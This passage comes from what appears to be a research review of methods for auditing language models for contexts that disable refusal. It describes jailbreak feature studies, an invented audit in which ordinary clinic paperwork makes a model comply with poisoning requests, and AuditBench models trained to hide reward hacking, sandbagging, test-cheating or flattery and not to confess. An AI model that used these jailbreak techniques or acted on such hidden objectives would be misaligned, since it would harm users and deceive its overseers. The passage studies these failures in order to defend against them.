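|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Suppressors × 2 | −24% | 9% |
| Suppressors × 4 | −35% | 18% |
| Suppressors × 8 | −42% | 29% |
| Random active features from the same layers × 8 | −6% | 5% |

The effect grew with the size of the change and was much smaller for random features. But the suppressors may also affect other parts of the model, so some refusals may have flipped for reasons unrelated to the chosen safety feature. A further test could amplify the suppressors while keeping that feature at its normal activation. If the model still refused, the suppressors would be causing compliance through that feature.

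The reverse intervention, turning the suppressors down on a jailbroken prompt, made the safety feature more active but seldom restored refusal. Setting the feature to its activation on the original refused prompt restored refusal in only 27 of 182 cases (14.8%), all in Gemma-2-2B. Swain and Dutta conclude that refusal depends on several features, so removing one can break it but restoring one is not enough. This agrees with LOCA, which needed six to nine changes on average to restore refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B.

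The conclusion is plausible, but the reverse test is weak evidence for it. Only three of the ten features had lost activation under the jailbreak, and restoring those brought back refusal in 10% to 25% of cases. The highest rate, 30%, came from a feature whose average activation had risen from 1.3 to 24.3, so setting it to its original level apparently meant lowering it. Some refusals may have returned just because the intervention disturbed the model. The instruction-tuned models would be a better test, since more of their features had lost activation.

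Restoring many features together works better. Assogba and colleagues shifted selected features towards the values they take on the plain request, which made four models safer against 13 kinds of attack. This often required changing tens to hundreds of features, and the models followed ordinary instructions less well as they became safer.

### Backups that wake when other features are removed

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) searched for sets of features whose removal makes a model stop refusing. They studied the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 861 harmful prompts.

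For each prompt, the researchers selected the features whose output aligned most closely with the refusal direction, adding more until switching them all off made the model comply. They then tested these features in blocks of five and discarded blocks that barely changed the probability that the answer would begin with "I", as refusals often do. This left 110 different features across all the prompts for Llama and 2,538 for Gemma. Switching off the same number of random active features produced no jailbreaks in Llama and five in Gemma.

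The search selected 77 features in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma for prompts on which they were inactive. Leaving these features out of the set to be switched off reduced successful jailbreaks from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though switching off an inactive feature should have no effect. Removing the active features had apparently activated some of the inactive ones, which then had to be switched off too. Researchers call this the hydra effect.

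In Llama, the backups may be partly an artefact. When the researchers removed the active features, 74% of the backups became active on system tokens, and about 97% of those did so on the marker that opens the text. The model processes this marker before anything else, so the harmful request cannot affect the marker's activations. In their own work, Yeo and colleagues excluded the marker because its activations are abnormally large and uninformative.

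The backup features in Gemma are more convincing than those in Llama because they became active on a wider range of tokens. When Prakash and colleagues activated them during a harmless question about meditation, the model described meditation as potentially harmful, and with stronger activation it refused to answer. The same experiment on Llama produced mostly garbled text containing the word "no".

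Swain and Dutta flipped more than half of refusals with single features, although switching off one feature should rarely end refusal if backups are common. Specialisation might explain this, since a narrow feature may have no backup, while several others can replace a broad one. In Gemma-2-2B, they found the highest criticality in a feature for requests to disclose confidential information and the lowest in one that covered nearly every kind of harm.

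Backups also complicate the search for inhibitors. A backup may be silent because the model's main safety features are working, not because the context has disabled anything. An auditor who finds negative edges leading into a silent safety feature should check whether those edges come from other safety features or from features that the context activated.

The two searches also favour different features. Swain and Dutta ranked their ten Qwen3-8B features by how closely each one's output matched the refusal direction, which is the first step of Prakash and colleagues' method. Only one of the top five in this ranking had lost activation under the jailbreak, compared with four of the top five by their own score. Removing the highest-scoring features makes the model comply, yet their outputs pointed away from refusal and towards the direction associated with jailbreaks. The direction of a feature's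 output may therefore be a poor guide to what the feature does.

### Comparing good and bad answers to one prompt

When a prompt produces a good answer on some runs and a bad one on others, an auditor can compare the two answers without rewriting the prompt. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method from OpenAI that makes this comparison and estimates which features caused the difference.

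Let a be the activation vector at one token of the prompt, ā the average vector over many prompts, and d the feature's direction. Let g be the gradient of the loss, which is lower when the model is more likely to produce a given answer. The feature's contribution to that answer is about

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d).

The method averages δ over the prompt's tokens for each answer, then subtracts the good answer's average from the bad answer's. Suppose a feature is 2 units above its average, and g · d is −0.3 for the bad answer and +0.1 for the good one. The feature contributes 0.6 to the bad answer and −0.2 to the good one, a difference of 0.8 in favour of the bad answer.

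The researchers applied this to two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and, as a result, behaved badly in other areas. The other sometimes wrongly endorsed a user's beliefs. From 35 pairs of answers for the first model and 148 for the second, they selected the 100 features with the largest differences, then strengthened or weakened each one and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. More of these features changed the behaviour than of the 100 whose activations differed most between the faulty model and a well-behaved one.

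The same feature, associated with outrage and provocative political writing, came first in both cases. Strengthening it increased general bad behaviour by 53% and inappropriate agreement by 40%. Auditors could therefore test whether angry political text in the context has a similar effect.

The method is not designed to find silent features. It gives most inactive features almost no credit or blame, because most features are inactive on most prompts and so an inactive feature is usually close to its average. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that the gradient alone identifies features that *could* produce an answer, whether or not they are active. To find silent safety features, an auditor could list candidates using the gradient of a refusal, then check which ones have strong negative edges from active features.

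### From suppressors to new test contexts

An auditor would benefit most from a list of the features that suppress safety features. For example, if a safety feature has strong negative edges from features for software manuals, the auditor could put ordinary software manuals before harmful requests and measure whether the model refuses less often. The list would narrow the search to a few concepts, possibly including some that nobody would have thought to try.

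Nobody seems to have shown that such a list predicts new disabling contexts. Swain and Dutta identified suppressors and amplified them inside the model, but did not write and test prompts based on them. They interpreted ten of the safety features but none of the suppressors. The framings in their jailbreaks came from PAIR, and auditors already knew that fiction and educational pretexts can weaken refusals.

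The closest evidence comes from Assogba and colleagues, who selected features using five attacks that add text around a request. Changing those features also helped against attacks not used in the selection, including six that reword the request, so features that one context changes can matter in others. But this is evidence about defending against known attacks, not about predicting which harmless-looking text will cause a failure.

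Labels could also mislead an auditor. When Prakash and colleagues asked people to match Llama's features to categories of harm, their choices agreed with the features' activations only 13.42% of the time. The researchers also cite a finding that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. A suppressor found with one autoencoder may be missing from another, so an auditor should check whether the same concept appears in both.

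Testing the list directly would take fairly little work. The auditor could write 20 ordinary passages about the concepts on the list and 20 of similar length about other active features with no negative edges to the safety features. The auditor would then place each passage before the same harmful requests, none of which had been used to make the list. If the first group lowered refusal more often than the second, the list would have some predictive value. Adding a third group, written by an experienced red-teamer who had not seen the list, would show whether using the list works better than an expert's guesses.

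## Comparing the methods and combining them in one audit

Researchers have rarely tried more than one or two of these methods on the same disabling context, so comparisons must rely mostly on separate studies.

| Method | Access | Starts from | Returns | Main cost | Typical false finding | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Black-box | A behaviour to break | Contexts that break it | Expert hours or thousands of automated attempts | Contexts padded with parts that do nothing | Contexts unlike the tricks the attacker knows |
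| Gradient-based generation | White-box | A score to raise | Texts that raise it | Hundreds of model runs per round | Nonsense that satisfies the score | Precise triggers with no partial effect |
| Contrastive input search | Black-box | A failing context, or a list of candidate elements | The elements that matter | Hundreds of answers per context | An effect of length, grammar or a changed task | Elements that can replace one another |
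| Transcript replay | Black-box, plus the transcript | A recorded failure | The evidence that changes the action | Dozens of reruns per edit | Behaviour that depends on the tools being simulated | Failures that have not happened yet |
| Activation patching | White-box | A refused and an answered prompt | Layers and tokens where refusal is lost | One run per location, or gradient estimates | Refusal caused by disrupting the model | Components with backups |
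| Feature attribution | White-box, plus a transcoder | One prompt, or a contrastive pair | Features that raise or lower refusal | Training the transcoder, then studying each graph | Negative edges that don't affect the answer | Silent features and attention patterns |

Auditors can discover a disabling context with red-teaming or gradient-based generation. They can use patching only to explain a context they have already found. The same is usually true of attribution, although Swain and Dutta ranked suppressed features using only refused prompts.

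Contrastive search can explain a known failure through deletion or find a new one through addition. Replay mostly explains known failures, but an auditor also discovers a new one if an edit makes a careful agent act carelessly.

### Contests to find hidden behaviours

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from contests in which organisers train an unusual behaviour into a model and auditors try to find it without being told what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a contest using a model with a concealed objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its developers did not intend. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another 2025 contest, run by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Contests between people are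 a slow way to compare tools because nobody can repeat a contest after learning the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an agent. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B by training each of 14 hidden behaviours into the model in four ways. Half the versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. They then trained every version not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method.

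The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and set its system prompt, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool given to the agent | Success over all 56 models |
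|---|---|
| Batches of text for the model to continue, without chat formatting | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, one input at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

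A second model wrote the batches, each with 20 or 100 varied inputs. The same techniques were no better than chat when the agent had to write each input itself, partly because it often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. No tool sent the audited model a batch of ordinary questions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the techniques rather than the number of inputs.

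The training method made a large difference. Batches of text completion succeeded on about 85% of runs with the document-trained models, which is consistent with the technique producing more text of the kind those models learned from. The overall success rate was 58%, which implies about 31% on the conversation-trained models. When those models had also received the stricter training against confession, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

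White-box tools helped the agent only on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. On those models, the average success rate was 46.9% with a white-box tool and 40.2% with chat alone. White-box tools made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the milder training, and they lowered success by three to four percentage points on models with the stricter training. Even at their best, they did worse than the batch tools.

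Sparse autoencoders were of little use overall but helped in one case. A document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation when asked about specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder, which showed features for regulation and criticism of government. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs when it used batches of answers whose openings had been written for the model.

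Some tools misled the agent. Pushing a model's activations towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have, and the agent then investigated those. In other cases the agent had good evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing code to fit the tests. The autoencoder showed features for programming-contest formats in this model, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

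These results may underestimate white-box methods. The agent saw autoencoder features from 50 fixed, generic prompts, which may reveal little about a behaviour that appears only in a particular context. A more capable agent might also make better use of the same evidence. The benchmark measures missed behaviours better than false alarms, because every model has a behaviour to find and the agent can get nine of its ten guesses wrong without penalty.

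### Hidden behaviours and disabling contexts

An auditor in AuditBench has to work out what the model does wrong, whereas someone looking for a disabling context already knows which behaviour to watch and has to work out when it disappears. None of the benchmark's 14 behaviours is a loss of refusal, and all of them come from deliberate training, which may leave clearer traces than an unintended failure.

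Several of the behaviours depend on context, so there is some overlap. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else, so a mention of Anthropic in effect disables its honesty. Chat alone rarely revealed this, and no white-box tool helped. Having the model write batches of user messages revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

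That technique recovers the context from what the model learned in training, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner did with memorised triggers. It would be less likely to work on a natural disabling context, because the model may never have seen examples that paired the context with the failure. AuditBench is therefore a better guide to how auditors fail to benefit from good tools than to how often they would find a disabling context.

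### A hypothetical audit from start to finish

The following audit is hypothetical, with invented numbers. A developer wants to use an open-weight model as an assistant in veterinary clinics. The auditor writes 60 requests that each state an intention to poison a person, so nothing in a clinic's records could justify answering. The auditor uses 20 of these requests to search for contexts and 20 to explain what the search finds, and holds back the last 20. With no added context, the model complies 2% of the time. The auditor decides in advance that a context must raise that rate by at least 10 percentage points to count as disabling.

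**Broad red-teaming.** An attacker model writes 600 contexts, divided equally among 12 strategies, one of which is to imitate ordinary clinic paperwork. The auditor collects 20 answers for each context. At least three answers comply in 24 of the contexts, compared with about four contexts expected by chance. When the auditor retests the 24 with 50 new answers each, the effect persists in 17. The auditor picks one that imitates paperwork, because clinics will produce similar contexts without trying to get around the model's safety behaviours.

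If no context had held up, the auditor would have tested the attacker on a model with a known weakness. If the attacker had failed there too, the auditor would have needed to improve it and search again. If it had succeeded, the auditor would have stopped and reported an upper limit on the failure rate for contexts of this kind. If all 17 contexts had used the same strategy, the auditor would have repeated the search with more weight on novelty.

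**Reduction.** The paperwork has eight elements. In the deletion test, the model refuses again when the auditor removes either a table of drug doses or an instruction to fill in every field of a form. In the addition test, which starts with none of the eight elements, the table alone produces 4% compliance, the instruction alone 6%, and the two together 42%. The interaction is 0.42 − 0.04 − 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.34, so most of the effect depends on having both.

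The auditor then replaces the drug table with an equally long table of stationery, and compliance falls to 7%. If the stationery table had worked as well, the subject of the table would not matter, and the auditor would investigate its layout instead. If the effect had appeared for only one or two of the 20 requests, it might depend on their wording, and the auditor would choose another of the 17 contexts.

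**Patching.** The two tables give the auditor a contrastive pair of equal length. Before patching, the auditor checks whether the model's harm signal is still present at the end of the request. Here it is intact and the refusal signal is weak, so the auditor looks for an inhibitor. If the drug table had removed the harm signal, the auditor would look for what concealed the harm instead.

Copying activations from the stationery run into the drug run, at a few middle layers just after the request, restores refusal in 60% of complete answers. A control patch from an unrelated harmless prompt restores it in 6%. If the two figures had been similar, the auditor would have tried smaller patches. If none of those had done better than the control, the auditor would have stopped and reported the context without an explanation.

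**Attribution.** One of the features active at that location is for threats to a person. Its input drops from 4.0 with the stationery table to 0.6 with the drug table. Weaker positive edges account for 0.4 of the drop and stronger negative edges for 3.0. Most of the negative input comes from a group of features for calculating doses by body weight, so this group becomes the suspected inhibitor.

To test it, the auditor amplifies that group in runs where the model refused. This ends 30% of the refusals, while amplifying random active features ends 5%. When the auditor also holds the threat feature at its normal level, only 7% of the refusals end, so the inhibitor seems to act mainly through that feature. If the positive edges had accounted for most of the loss, the auditor would have no inhibitor to name and would return to patching to find where the input had weakened. If the graph had led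 mostly to error nodes, the auditor would have to stop without finding a cause.

**New contexts.** The auditor writes 20 ordinary passages about doses that depend on weight, such as a sheep farmer's newsletter and a guide to treating aquarium fish, and 20 control passages about other features that were active with the drug table. A colleague who has seen only the clinic paperwork writes 20 more. The auditor pairs all 60 with the instruction to fill in every field, because the drug table had little effect without it.

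A gradient search for fluent text that activates the inhibitor can suggest further subjects, and it checks whether the inhibitor is labelled correctly. If the inhibitor responded mostly to numbers in columns, the label "dosing by weight" would be wrong, and the auditor would go back to attribution before testing anything.

In the confirmation step, the auditor uses the 20 held-back requests for the first time and collects five fresh answers to each request for every passage. Thirteen of the passages about dosing raise compliance by at least 10 points, compared with one of the control passages and six of the colleague's. The auditor has therefore used the inhibitor to predict new disabling contexts. It is less certain that this worked better than the colleague's predictions, because a gap as large as 13 to 6 would arise by chance about one time in 18 if the two sets were equally good. The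 auditor would need to test more passages to find out.

If the dosing passages had done no better than the controls, the clinic paperwork would still be a disabling context, but the explanation would apply only to the original prompt. The auditor could return to attribution with another theory but would need new held-back requests, because the old ones would have influenced that theory.

The audit uses about 23,000 answers, not counting the runs for patching and attribution, and just over half come from the first search. If the failure had happened during a long agent session, the auditors would already have the context in the transcript, and they would replay it with edits instead of running the first two stages.

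### Who can run such an audit

Anyone with enough computing power can run the whole audit on an open-weight model. Outsiders can usually run only the black-box parts on the leading commercial models. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface that included the model's unedited reasoning. METR could also use a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. This access is enough for red-teaming and contrastive search, but not for patching or attribution. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's post about the results.

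An outsider could find an inhibitor in an open model and test the resulting passages on a closed one. A positive result would be useful whatever the reason, but a negative one would show very little because the closed model might have a different inhibitor or none.

Testing only the finished model has other limits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks can arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that many risks depend on the monitoring and procedures around the model. Access to earlier versions from training would also let an auditor check when a disabling context began to work.

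Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems, including information too sensitive to publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), describes their access as close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. If the risk-assessment team can patch activations, METR's staff presumably can too.

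OpenAI gives assessors narrower access, which differs by organisation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors in November. According to passages quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. These can include versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

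METR's assignment is the closest to a broad search for failures. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, looking for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access, and can run experiments to try to elicit the misbehaviour. It can also sample from versions of the model saved during the run.

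A six-person team from Apollo Research has four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) emphasises Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

Only Goodfire's assignment explicitly involves analysing a model's internals, as patching and attribution require. But its results are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will also publish some findings.

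Transluce has six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models and their unedited reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this is not comparable to employee-like access. Transluce's staff can run some of their own tools and read many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, which could provide starting points for replays. They may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

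Critics told NPR that this falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Such access matters for finding disabling contexts because employees may already have noticed odd failures that an outsider wouldn't think to test. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

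Even an auditor with enough access may be unable to publish the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers. A company would have a further reason to withhold a disabling context, because attackers could use it. But if the auditor can publish only that such a context exists, nobody outside the company can repeat the test or check whether other models fail the same way.
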